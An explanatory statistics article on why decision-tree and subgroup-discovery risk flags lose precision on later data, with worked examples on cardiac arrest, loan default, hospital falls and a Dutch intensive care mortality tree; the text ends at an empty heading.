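# Why rule-based risk flags lose precision on later data

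## Risk flags, and the ways their precision can fall

A risk flag marks a case as likely to have some outcome. It might mark a patient as likely to die, a borrower as likely to default, or a card payment as likely to be fraudulent. Many flags are based on a rule of the form "if A and B, then flag". Analysts usually find such a rule by searching past cases with known outcomes for a small group in which nearly all had the outcome. When a hospital or bank then applies the rule to new cases, the share of flagged cases that have the outcome is often lower than it was in the old data. The death rate among flagged patients, for example, might be 80% in the old records and 60% a few years later.

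Part of that drop may have nothing to do with time, because the rule may never have been as precise as it looked. The rest can come from a rarer outcome, a different mix of people meeting the condition, a real change in who has the outcome, a new definition of the outcome, or people's responses to the flag. These causes need different fixes.

### A small tree, read as rules

Decision trees are a standard source of such rules, and the best-known method for growing one is CART (classification and regression trees). Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Of 168 people in cardiac arrest, paramedics revived 24 on the spot. The aim was to predict revival from fourteen facts available at about the time the paramedics arrived, such as age, sex and the delay before first care. The arithmetic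 is the same for predicting default or death.

CART begins with all 168 patients in one group and tries out ways of dividing it in two. To compare them it needs a measure of how mixed a group is, and the usual choice is the Gini index. If a share $p$ of the group has the outcome,

$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all members are alike and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half have the outcome. The program computes the index for both groups that a candidate split would create, averages the two in proportion to group size, and keeps the split with the lowest average.

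For the cardiac patients, the best first split was on initial heart rhythm. Paramedics revived 22 of the 35 patients who had ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia (rhythms that an electric shock can often correct), and two of the other 133. The split lowers the index from 0.245 for the whole group to a weighted average of 0.121, which removes about half of the mixture. CART then finds the best split within each of the two groups, and repeats the process until the groups reach a minimum size (five, in this case) or no split helps.

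Therneau and Atkinson show why counting wrong predictions is a poor way to judge a split. In a group where 80% of cases lack the outcome, a split might produce one subgroup where 54% lack it and another where all do. The best guess is "no outcome" in both subgroups, as it was before the split, so the number of errors stays the same. But the split is useful because it isolates cases that all lack the outcome, and the Gini index falls from 0.32 to about 0.22.

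A tree grown like this is almost certainly too detailed, because its last splits fit accidents of the sample. CART therefore prunes it, using a score that charges a price for every leaf, or end group, of the tree:

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|.$$

Here $R(T)$ is the error of tree $T$, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the penalty per leaf. A penalty of zero keeps the whole tree, and a very high one removes every split. The program chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, grows trees on nine, tests them on the tenth, repeats this for each part, and picks the $\alpha$ with the lowest total error. Pruning cut the revival tree from ten leaves to four and left only three of the fourteen variables. Each leaf can be read as an if-then rule, because it corresponds to one path of conditions from the top of the tree.

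| If the first rhythm was … | and the patient … | Revived | Not revived | Share revived | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fibrillation or tachycardia | improved after defibrillation | 20 | 5 | 80% | 15% |
| fibrillation or tachycardia | did not improve after defibrillation | 2 | 8 | 20% | 6% |
| anything else | improved after drugs | 2 | 31 | 6% | 20% |
| anything else | did not improve after drugs | 0 | 100 | 0% | 60% |

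If the top line is the flag, its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, is 20 out of 25, or 80%. Medicine calls this positive predictive value. The flag's *coverage*, the share of all cases that it flags, is 25 out of 168, or 15%. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the outcome, is 24 out of 168, or 14%. Precision means little without the base rate. A precision of 80% is impressive here because only 14% of patients revive, but the flag would be worthless if 80% of all patients revived.

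Unlike a tree, which has to put every case in a leaf, subgroup discovery searches only for describable groups in which the outcome is unusually common. One way to do this is to grow a CART tree and keep its best leaf. High precision is easy to get in a tiny group, so the search has to weigh precision against size. Atzmueller (2015), in *Subgroup Discovery*, gives the typical score as $n^a(t_P - t_0)$, where $n$ is the size of the group, $t_P$ its outcome rate, $t_0$ the base rate, and $a$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much size counts. The 25-patient leaf scores higher than the 35-patient group from the first split when $a$ is 0 or 0.5, but the larger group scores slightly higher when $a$ is 1, although its precision is only 63%. Setting $a$ to 1 ranks groups in the same order as "weighted relative accuracy", the measure that Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues (2004) use in *Subgroup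 Discovery with CN2-SD*. The best rule therefore depends on the chosen value of $a$, and low values, which favour small, pure groups, also favour groups whose precision is based on very few cases.

### Optimism and time loss

The 80% is a *training precision*: it comes from the same patients whose records shaped the rule. A *same-period holdout* is a set of cases from the training period that the analysts kept out of the search for rules. A *later-period test* uses cases that arose after the training period ended. With a precision from each, the total fall divides exactly:

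$$\underbrace{\text{training} - \text{later}}_{\text{total fall}} = \underbrace{(\text{training} - \text{holdout})}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{(\text{holdout} - \text{later})}_{\text{time loss}}$$

If a rule's precision is 80% on its training data, 72% on the holdout and 60% on later cases, it has fallen by 20 points. The 8-point drop from training to holdout is optimism, and the 12-point drop from holdout to later cases is loss over time.

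Optimism arises because a search through many groups tends to pick ones whose precision was high by chance in that sample. The medical reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* calls the training result "apparent performance" and tells developers always to estimate how inflated it is. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal validation, which checks for overfitting on the population that produced the model, from temporal validation, which checks whether the performance carries over to patients from a different period.

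A random holdout cannot reveal time loss. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) quotes the statistician Bruce Hoadley, who notes that the test sample is supposed to represent the future but is "usually a random sample of the current population". A later-period test without a holdout measures only the sum of optimism and time loss, so a 20-point fall might be entirely optimism. In that case, repeating the same search on fresher data would just produce another rule that looks better than it is.

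Both differences are also subject to sampling noise. Suppose the true precision is 70% throughout, and the holdout and the later test each contain 100 flagged cases. The gap between the two measured precisions then has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a measured time loss of 10 points could be due to chance.

### A rarer outcome

If time loss is larger than chance explains, something has changed. *Drift* is the general term for a change over time in the mix of cases or in how their features relate to the outcome. A change in the base rate is the simplest kind to quantify.

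Two more quantities are necessary here. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the rule flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that it leaves unflagged. Writing $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

The numerator is the correct flags and the denominator is all flags. In 10,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, 1,000 have the outcome, and a rule with a sensitivity of 0.5 flags 500 of them. With a specificity of 0.98, it also flags 2% of the other 9,000, which is 180. Precision is 500 out of 680, or about 74%. If the base rate falls to 5%, correct flags drop to 250, false ones rise slightly to 190, and precision is 250 out of 440, or about 57%. The rule still flags half of the cases with the outcome and 2% of the rest, so precision falls only because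 fewer cases have the outcome.

This calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of the outcome among flagged cases equal the odds in the whole population times the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The cardiac flag has a likelihood ratio of 24 and the population odds of revival are 1 to 6, so the odds among flagged patients are 4 to 1, which is the 80% precision in the table. If the base rate halved to 7%, the same rule would have a precision of 65%.

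Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the term "prior probability shift" for when an outcome becomes rarer or more common but the cases with it, and the cases without it, look the same as before. Real populations may not fit this description. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that many diseases vary in degree, that tests mostly go wrong on people near the dividing line, and that the number of people near the line changes along with the base rate. A test that moves to a population with less disease will typically lose sensitivity and gain specificity. They imagine a doctor whose patients have a 10% rate of bacterial infection. One report, which compared infected hospital patients with people from an orthopaedic clinic, gives a sensitivity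 and specificity of 97% each, and the formula then gives a precision of 78%. Another, from the general population, gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, and the precision is 50%. The base-rate formula is a good first correction, but changes in sensitivity and specificity may explain a fall in precision that it doesn't account for.

### A different mix inside the leaf

A leaf lumps together everyone who meets its conditions, and those people need not share the same risk. Imagine a leaf of borrowers who missed a payment soon after changing jobs. Some had lost their old job and took a worse one; others moved to a better job and forgot to update a standing order. Say that the job-losers make up 60% of the leaf and have a 90% risk of default, while the forgetful make up 40% and have a 30% risk. The precision of the leaf is

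$$0.6\times 0.9 + 0.4\times 0.3 = 66\%.$$

A few years later the shares are 30% and 70%, and the precision is

$$0.3\times 0.9 + 0.7\times 0.3 = 48\%.$$

The flag has lost 18 points, although a borrower of either type is exactly as likely to default as before.

When only the mix of cases changes and the risk given all the features stays the same (covariate shift), a model with the right risk for every combination of features remains right. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that this can fail when the features are reduced to something coarser, such as a handful of groups. It holds in general only if the grouping is "sufficient", meaning that a case's group carries all the information about its risk that the full features carry. A grouping into four leaves will rarely meet that condition. Tasche also notes that a pure base-rate shift is still a pure base-rate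 shift after the features are coarsened, so the formula in the previous section works as well for a crude leaf as for an elaborate model.

An analyst can see the mix changing only if the bank recorded the reason for the job change. The analyst can then split the leaf by reason and find that the risk in each group has stayed the same. Without that record, the analyst can see only that the leaf's members have become less risky overall.

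### A changed relation between features and outcome

Precision can also fall because people in the leaf have become less risky. If the leaf keeps its original 60/40 mix but the job-losers' risk falls from 90% to 60%, perhaps because a new insurance scheme covers their repayments, precision is $0.6\times 0.6 + 0.4\times 0.3$, or 48% again. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and rank it as the hardest of the three standard types of shift to deal with. Precision alone can't show whether the mix or the risks have changed, but the right repair depends on which it was, since a new mix requires splitting the leaf further and new risks require new data.

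The mix of cases and their risks can change together. With a 30/70 mix and the lower risk for job-losers, precision is 39%, a fall of 27 points. The share of the fall attributed to each change depends on which is made first. Changing the mix first attributes 18 points to the mix and 9 to the risk, while changing the risk first reverses those figures. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing the old and new risks on one common mix of cases. With a halfway mix of 45/55, precision is 57% under the old risks and 43.5% under the new ones, so the changed risk accounts for 13.5 points and the changed mix for the other 13.5. This split still depends on the common mix chosen, but the choice is explicit.

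### New definitions, and reactions to the flag

Precision can also change while every borrower behaves as before. Many outcomes are defined by a threshold on a continuous scale. Hand's example is default, which lenders commonly define as three months of arrears, though they might prefer four if economic conditions changed. If 66 of 100 flagged customers fall three months behind and only 50 of them reach four, the new definition lowers precision from 66% to 50%. Lenders could recompute the old results under the new definition, but only if they kept the underlying payment records, and Hand remarks that often they have not. Recording errors have a milder effect. If 5% of the outcomes in each class start being recorded as the other, a leaf with a true precision of 80% will have a measured precision of 77%.

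A flag's precision can also change because people who see it, or know about it, act differently. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning of dangerously low blood pressure that prompts doctors to give fluids in time. If 80 of 100 flagged patients were heading for the event and treatment saves half of those, recorded precision falls from 80% to 40% because the warning worked. Conversely, when doctors withhold a scarce treatment from patients flagged as likely to die, more of them die and the flag looks more accurate than it is. Researchers call predictions that alter their own outcomes performative, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys the field. Fraudsters are a separate case because they have a strong incentive to learn what triggers a flag and avoid it.

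### Calibration, discrimination and label delay

Studies of how prediction models age often report calibration and discrimination instead of the precision of a single rule. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a decision tree, it is directly linked to precision. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the scikit-learn software library, explains that the predicted probability for a case is the fraction of training cases in its leaf that had the outcome. The cardiac leaf predicts an 80% chance of revival for everyone in it. If 65% of later patients in that leaf revive, its calibration error and its total fall in precision are both 15 points.

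*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks cases with the outcome above those without it. It is commonly measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four-leaf cardiac tree has an AUC of 0.96 on its own training data. Suppose again that the base rate halves while the revived patients, and the others, look the same as before. The AUC stays at 0.96 because it depends only on how the two groups compare with each other. The flag's precision still drops from 80% to 65%, so a steady AUC is not evidence that precision has held steady.

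All of these measures need true outcomes, which arrive late. *Label delay* is the time between flagging a case and learning its true outcome. Hand gives the example of a 24-month loan. A default can show up in month five, but the lender cannot call a loan good until the term ends. If an analyst counts only the flagged loans with a settled outcome after one year, every one of them will have defaulted (early repayments aside), for a precision of 100%. A fair count has to wait for the full term, and by then the lender has been using the rule for two years.

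## Selection: a leaf that was never as precise as it looked

Suppose 20% of borrowers in a population default, and nothing on the application form is related to who does. A program sorts 10,000 past loans from this population into 200 leaves of 50 and reports the leaf with the highest default rate. Every leaf has a true default rate of 20%, but the program will still report one whose observed rate is highest by chance.

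The number of defaults $X$ in a single leaf follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{50}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{50-k}.$$

A leaf has 10 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and a 0.63% chance of having 18 or more. The chance that none of the 200 leaves reaches 18 is $(1-0.0063)^{200}$, or about 28%, so the best leaf has at least 18 defaults in 72% of runs. It has at least 19 in only 40% of runs, so the median is 18 out of 50, a default rate of 36%.

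If the winning rule flags 50 fresh loans from the same period, the expected number of defaults is 10, because the borrowers it picks out have a true default rate of 20%. Training precision was 36% and holdout precision is about 20%, so the optimism is 16 points and the time loss is zero. An analyst who skips the holdout and waits for next year's loans will see the same fall from 36% to 20%, and will probably attribute it to changes in the economy.

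An ordinary significance test is misleading here because it assumes the leaf was chosen in advance, and this one wasn't. Under that assumption, 18 defaults out of 50 against an expected 10 has a p-value of 0.006, which most people would call strong evidence.

Chance can also hide a leaf that really is riskier. Suppose one of the 200 leaves has a true default rate of 30%. It typically shows about 15 defaults, fewer than the highest count among the other 199, and it ranks first on its own only about one time in seven. A leaf with a true rate of 50% would rank first about 95% of the time, and its measured rate would be close to its true rate. Selection overstates the top leaf's rate most when the real differences between leaves are small compared with the noise.

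### What drives the gap

This is the median default rate in the best leaf, when every leaf has a true rate of 20%:

| Cases per leaf | Best of 10 leaves | Best of 200 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| 50 | 28% | 36% | 44% |
| 200 | 24.5% | 28% | 31.5% |

A rough formula covers the whole table. With $N$ leaves of $n$ cases and a true rate of $p$,

$$\text{optimism}\approx z_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

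The square root is the standard error of one leaf's rate, which is 5.7 points for a leaf of 50 cases. The multiplier $z_N$ is the number of standard errors by which the luckiest leaf's observed rate typically exceeds its true rate. It is about 1.5 for 10 leaves, 2.7 for 200 and 3.8 for 10,000, so searching 10,000 leaves instead of 200 adds only about one standard error. Leaf size has a stronger effect. Increasing it from 50 cases to 200 halves the optimism, from 16 points to 8.

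### Why a real search is worse

The 200 leaves in the example were fixed before anyone looked at the defaults. CART has no such list because it also chooses the cut-points. With 20 numerical features that each take 100 values, there are 99 cut-points per feature and two directions for each ("above" or "below"), which makes 3,960 possible conditions and nearly eight million pairs of conditions. Many of those pairs pick out almost the same borrowers, so the effective number of independent chances is smaller and hard to work out, but it is usually well above 200.

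The search is also adaptive, meaning that each step starts from the lucky result of the step before. Suppose the program takes the leaf with 18 defaults among 50 loans and looks for a second condition among twenty more yes/no features, all irrelevant, each of which splits the leaf into two halves of 25. The best half typically contains 13 of the 18 defaults. The two-condition rule then has a training precision of 52%, but its true precision is still 20%.

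A search for high precision also favors small leaves. In the table, the luckiest of 200 leaves reaches 45% precision when each leaf has 20 cases, but only 28% when each has 200, so a search that allows both sizes will nearly always return a small one. Setting the size exponent $a$ in Atzmueller's score to 0.5 can correct this, because the score is then proportional to the number of standard errors above the base rate, and lucky leaves of every size score about the same.

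In *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues tested a rule learner on 300 artificial data sets with ten yes/no features each. Five features were irrelevant. They set a random probability of the outcome for every combination of the other five, so they could calculate the true precision of any rule. On every data set, the learner found a rule with a training precision of 100%, but the true precision of those rules averaged 68%. Because the training precision was always the same, it couldn't be used to tell the good rules from the bad. They present this as one case of a general problem described by Jensen and Cohen, in which an algorithm compares many candidates, keeps the highest score, and treats that score as if it came from a single candidate.

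Small leaves also predict badly on ordinary data sets. Machine-learning researchers call them "small disjuncts". An early study, *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989), used two data sets. Weiss's *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning* extended the work to thirty, using a tree-growing program called C4.5 with its pruning turned off. On the Vote data set, leaves that had correctly classified four or fewer training cases made 5% of the correct predictions on test cases and 73% of the errors. The largest leaf, with 23% of the training cases, made no test errors. The pattern was much weaker on data sets where the whole tree predicted badly, because the large leaves were unreliable there too. Some of the errors in small leaves may come from cases that are hard to classify by any method, so Weiss's figures don't measure optimism alone.

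### Pruning the tree

Cross-validated pruning is the usual first defence. In the loan example, it would normally leave a tree with no splits, because splits on irrelevant features don't reduce the error on held-out data.

In *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART*, Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) simulated data sets of 250 cases with no real subgroup and used several methods to search for one. CART with a limit on depth but no pruning reported a subgroup in every run. With pruning, it did so in 3% to 8% of runs. In a second set of simulations, where the program could report two subgroups, pruned CART's false alarm rate rose to between 14% and 20%.

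Pruning can also correct directly for the number of comparisons. A Bonferroni adjustment divides the significance threshold by that number, so a split chosen from 100 candidates has to meet a threshold 100 times as strict. Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, found that pruning with this adjustment leads to better trees, and took this as evidence that multiple testing is an important cause of overfitting.

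Pruning doesn't correct the rates in the leaves that survive, because the program still calculates them from the cases that shaped the tree. On the Vote data, pruning cut the error rate from 6.9% to 5.3%, but the errors were still heavily concentrated in the small leaves.

### Shrinking the rate towards the base rate

A cheap correction is the *m-estimate*, which mixes a leaf's rate with the base rate $\pi$. For a leaf with $s$ outcomes among $n$ cases it is

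$$\frac{s+m\pi}{n+m}.$$

This amounts to adding $m$ imaginary cases at the base rate. For the loan leaf, with 18 defaults out of 50 and a base rate of 20%, setting $m$ to 10 gives $(18+2)/60$, or 33%. Setting it to 50 gives 28%, and 100 gives 25%. Small leaves move the most, as they should. With $m$ at 50, the best 20-case leaf from the table falls from 45% to 27%, while the best 200-case leaf falls from 28% to 26%.

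The formula treats a lucky leaf the same as a good one. For a leaf with a true rate of 50% and 25 defaults out of 50, setting $m$ to 50 gives an estimate of 35%, which is 15 points too low. With the same $m$, the estimate for the lucky leaf is still 8 points too high.

Možina and colleagues found the same pattern in their artificial data. Setting the shrinkage parameter $m$ to 50 cut the typical error in a rule's estimated precision from about 34 points to about 9, but the estimates were still too high for weak rules and too low for strong ones. A larger $m$ did not help the search find better rules, and the average true precision of the rules it chose stayed between 66% and 68% at every setting.

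### Estimating the rate on separate cases

The more direct remedy is to choose the splits with one set of cases and estimate the rates with another. The analyst grows the tree on the first set, runs the second set through the unchanged tree, and replaces the original leaf rates with those from the second set. The second set played no part in choosing the leaf, so its rate there is unbiased. For the loan leaf, that rate would be about 20%.

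This leaves fewer cases for the search, which may then miss real groups. The new estimate is also noisy. With 50 fresh loans in the leaf, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

It also works only if the analyst doesn't change the tree or the choice of leaf afterwards. Someone who looks up all 200 leaves in the second set and keeps the best one has repeated the original search, and will typically get another leaf at 36%. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) present a tool that looks for groups in which an existing model performs unusually well or badly. They even divide their data into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for groups, testing those groups for significance and evaluating the results.

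### Testing several rules on a holdout

Often an analyst wants to carry several promising leaves forward. Each needs a test on the holdout, and the tests need a correction for their number, but the correction is much milder than it would be for the whole search. Suppose the holdout has 50 loans in each leaf and the analyst wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any leaf whose true rate is only 20%. With a Bonferroni correction:

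| Leaves tested | Defaults needed out of 50 | Chance that a leaf with a true rate of 40% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 90% |
| 10 | 19 | 66% |
| 200 | 22 | 33% |

A short list therefore makes a real finding much more likely to pass the correction. Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of accepting even one false rule. Other methods control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted rules that are false. Siegl and colleagues use one of these, the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which remains valid when the groups overlap. They calculate each group's p-value by comparing the group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the holdout.

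A rule that meets a minimum precision still needs to be compared with the base rate, because its precision can be lower than that rate. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) gives an example. A popular search method keeps every rule that passes one threshold for frequency and another for precision. For each of the top 197 million rules it found in Covtype, a standard data set, the predicted outcome was less common among the cases that met the rule's conditions than among the rest.

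Another approach builds the penalty into the search. Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021), in *Robust subgroup discovery*, name poor generalisation as one of the main problems with searches that simply return the top-ranked groups. Their algorithm adds a rule only if it improves the description of the data by enough to outweigh the complexity the rule adds, which they show is equivalent to a statistical test with a penalty for multiple comparisons. On 54 data sets, the algorithm generalised better to unseen cases than earlier methods.

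### Shuffling the outcomes

The Bonferroni correction requires a count of the comparisons, and nobody has a good count for an adaptive search. Shuffling the outcomes avoids the need for one. The analyst randomly reassigns the outcomes among the cases, which destroys any relation with the features, then reruns the complete search and records the best rule's score. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of best scores that the search produces when the features are unrelated to the outcomes.

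For the 200 leaves, about 72% of the shuffled runs would produce a best leaf with at least 18 defaults, so the original leaf is unremarkable. Only 2% would produce one with at least 22, so a leaf with 22 defaults would deserve attention.

Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics*, use a version of this method that they credit to Duivesteijn and Knobbe. They get the p-value from a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled scores. This is risky if each score is the highest of many values, because such maxima have a longer upper tail than a normal curve. In the loan example, a best leaf with 22 defaults would get a p-value of about 0.003 instead of the correct 0.02. Counting the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real data is safer, if there is enough computer time.

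Možina and colleagues use shuffling to correct the precision itself. In their worked example, half of 20 cases are positive, and the search finds a rule with two conditions that covers 10 cases, 8 of them positive. For a rule chosen in advance, a result this far from chance would have a probability of about 0.006. They suppose that, in searches on shuffled data, the best rule would reach such a result with a probability of 0.09. They then find the precision that would have a probability of 0.09 for a rule chosen in advance, which is about 69%, and use it in place of the original 80%.

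Shuffling tests whether any of the features matter, so it can miss a condition that adds nothing to a rule. Suppose borrowers who missed a payment really do default more often, and the search adds a meaningless condition about the day of the week on which they applied. The combined rule will easily beat the shuffled ones because of its first condition. To catch the meaningless one, the analyst has to compare the rule with the same rule minus that condition. Hämäläinen and Webb treat this as a separate test, and Siegl and colleagues offer a scoring option that subtracts the best score of any broader group.

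### Splitting or peeling: CART and PRIM

The main alternative to CART for finding a single high-risk group is the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every case and repeatedly peels off a thin slice, usually 5% to 10% of the cases in the box, from the top or bottom of one variable. Each time, it removes the slice that leaves the highest average outcome in the box. It stops when the box reaches a minimum size that the analyst has set, then tries pasting slices back on, in case an early peel removed too much.

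PRIM is patient because it removes only a thin slice of cases at a time. With 5% slices, it needs about 58 peels to get down to a twentieth of the cases. A tree that halves its groups gets there in four or five splits, so one bad split does far more damage than one bad peel.

Ott and Hapfelmeier compared PRIM and CART on data sets of 250 to 1,000 cases with six variables, two of which defined the true subgroup. The outcome was a continuous measurement, higher on average inside the subgroup, and they checked each method's answer on 10,000 new cases. PRIM did better in the harder settings, with few cases, small effects or more than one subgroup. When the subgroup was 5% of 250 cases and lay in the middle of the variables' ranges, pruned CART reported a subgroup in only 47% of runs, even with the largest effect they tried. PRIM, which searches for any box with a sufficiently high average, reported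 one in every run. CART was better at recovering subgroups that made up 20% or 40% of the cases, unless the effect was small. It was also better at recovering small subgroups at the edge of the range, which a couple of cuts can isolate.

The comparison somewhat favors PRIM. One of the two versions tested was given the true size of the subgroup in advance, which no real analyst would know. That version also reported a subgroup in every run when none existed, because it was set to return a box of a given size. In practice, the analyst picks a box by looking at a plot of average outcome against box size, and Ott and Hapfelmeier warn that too much of this involvement can lead to overfitting.

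They also tried both methods on medical records of 768 women, 35% of whom had tested positive for diabetes. CART's best leaf had two conditions, high blood glucose and a high body mass index, and contained 92 women, 87% of them positive. They set PRIM to find the largest box with at least 80% positive, and it returned one with 140 women and a rate of 80%. Both precisions were measured on the training data. The PRIM figure is especially hard to interpret because the box was chosen for reaching 80%. Switching from splitting to peeling changes which groups a search can find, but the chosen group's precision still has to be measured on new cases.

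### A hospital-falls tree

In *Mining geriatric assessment data for in-patient fall prediction models and high-risk subgroups*, Marschollek, Gövercin and colleagues (2012) analysed 5,176 stays at a geriatric hospital in Berlin. Patients fell during 493 of these stays, a base rate of 9.5%. The researchers grew a decision tree with C4.5 and evaluated it by cross-validation. The tree flagged 1,815 stays, and patients fell in 273 of them, a precision of 15%. The researchers reasonably concluded that this was too low to be useful.

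They then took five high-risk rules from the same tree, keeping only those that covered at least 100 cases and were at least 70% accurate. One applied to men over 75 with a low score for everyday functioning and no sign of depression. The paper reports accuracies of 72% to 84% "within the data set", but no test of these rules on held-out cases. The cross-validation measures overall performance, not the accuracy of five leaves chosen from the final tree for their high rates.

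The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The five rules describe separate groups, so if each covers at least 100 stays and at least 72% of those involved a fall, the rules together cover more than 350 of the 493 falls. A tree with such leaves should have done far better than 273 falls among 1,815 flags.

Selection may explain some of this, but with at least 100 cases per leaf it is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points or more. A more mundane possibility is that the reported accuracies are weighted. Marschollek and colleagues told the program to treat a missed fall as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Software can do that by counting every fall 20 times, and they don't say whether the rule accuracies include such weights. If they do, a reported 80% means odds of 4 to 1 after weighting, or 1 to 5 before it, which is a real fall rate of 17%. The whole range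 of 72% to 84% would shrink to roughly 11% to 21%, close to the tree's overall precision of 15%. This is a guess, though the arithmetic fits well. Running the five rules on a few hundred held-out stays would have exposed the problem, whatever its cause.

### What a holdout from the same period misses

Suppose the hospital had done all of this and found a rule with an unbiased estimate of its precision of 40%. These checks, like any random holdout, draw on the same period as the training data, July 2006 to December 2007, so none of them can detect a later change.

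A random holdout can even hide a change that has already happened. If the rule's precision was 50% in the first half of the period and 30% in the second, a random holdout mixes the two halves and gives 40%. The training precision is also about 40%, so the optimism is close to zero and the rule appears stable. The better estimate for the next patient is probably 30%.

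## Dutch intensive care: a mortality tree followed for five years

Testing a rule on later data can detect such a change. Dutch researchers did this with a decision tree that predicts whether very old intensive care patients will die in hospital. They published the tree in 2007 and checked it against more than five years of later admissions to the same units.

### The tree and its eleven leaves

The original study, *Identification of high-risk subgroups in very elderly intensive care unit patients* (de Rooij, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2007), used 6,867 admissions of patients aged 80 or over to 21 intensive care units between 1997 and 2003. About 31% of the patients died before leaving hospital. The researchers developed the tree on 4,578 admissions and kept the other 2,289 for validation.

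They grew and pruned it in much the same way as the cardiac tree, but chose the splits by entropy, $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, instead of the Gini index. The resulting tree, TM80+, uses eight variables and has eleven leaves.

The top split is on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). Patients who score 6 or below go straight into a leaf where 89.2% died. All the other leaves require a score of at least 7. Medical Algorithms' *CART Model of De Rooij et al to Identify High Risk Subgroups* lists the full set of conditions:

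| Admission | Further conditions | Died |
|---|---|---|
| any, with a coma score of 6 or below | none | 89% |
| medical or urgent surgery | urine under 0.75 litres in 24 hours, systolic blood pressure under 72 | 88% |
| planned surgery | urine under 1.25 litres, bicarbonate under 16.7 | 78% |
| medical or urgent surgery | urine under 0.75 litres, blood pressure 72 or over, blood pH under 7.35 | 67% |
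| medical or urgent surgery | urine 0.75 litres or over, urea 10.8 or over, on a ventilator, bicarbonate under 22.6 | 57% |
| medical or urgent surgery | the same, but bicarbonate 22.6 or over | 34% |
| medical or urgent surgery | urine 0.75 litres or over, urea 10.8 or over, no ventilator | 33% |
| medical or urgent surgery | urine under 0.75 litres, blood pressure 72 or over, pH 7.35 or over | 29% |
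| planned surgery | urine under 1.25 litres, bicarbonate 16.7 or over | 26% |
| medical or urgent surgery | urine 0.75 litres or over, urea under 10.8 | 24% |
| planned surgery | urine 1.25 litres or over | 12% |

The table doesn't show that the coma score was missing for 977 of the 6,867 admissions, and that the researchers treated those patients as fully alert. A comatose patient with no recorded score therefore went into another leaf. If the units later recorded the score more often, the coma leaf would contain different patients even if nobody's health had changed.

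### What the holdout tested

A flag set at a predicted risk above 80% picks out the top two leaves. In the validation set it flagged 210 patients, or 9.2%, and 184 of them died, a precision of 88%. The paper gives results at cut-offs of 50%, 70% and 80%, and subtracting one from the next shows how each band of leaves did:

| Predicted risk | Leaves | Died, development data | Patients in holdout | Died, holdout |
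|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 80% | 2 | 88% and 89% | 210 | 184 (88%) |
| 70% to 80% | 1 | 78% | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 50% to 70% | 2 | 57% and 67% | 250 | 133 (53%) |
| below 50% | 6 | 12% to 34% | 1,809 | 370 (20%) |

The optimism of the 80% flag is about one point, well within chance. Mortality in the leaf for planned surgery with low urine and low bicarbonate fell much further, from 78% to 60%. This leaf had only 49 patients in the development data, and a search tends to inflate the rates of leaves that small. But it also had only 20 holdout patients, and if their true mortality rate were 78%, 12 or fewer would still die about 6% of the time.

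The researchers put every third successive admission into the validation set, so the validation patients arrived in the same months and at the same units as the development patients. The results therefore don't measure how much performance the tree loses over time. The researchers could have used the same records to train the tree on admissions from 1997 to 2001 and test it on those from 2002 and 2003. They wrote that prognosis in intensive care may change and that anyone using the model for individual decisions would need to validate it repeatedly. They also advised against using it for such decisions yet, or for triage.

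The flag caught 184 of the 699 deaths (26%) and wrongly flagged 26 of the 1,590 survivors (1.6%), a likelihood ratio of 16. If overall mortality fell from 31% to 25% and nothing else changed, precision would drop only from 88% to 84%. A large fall in precision would therefore need some other cause, such as better treatment for patients in coma.

### The rival model

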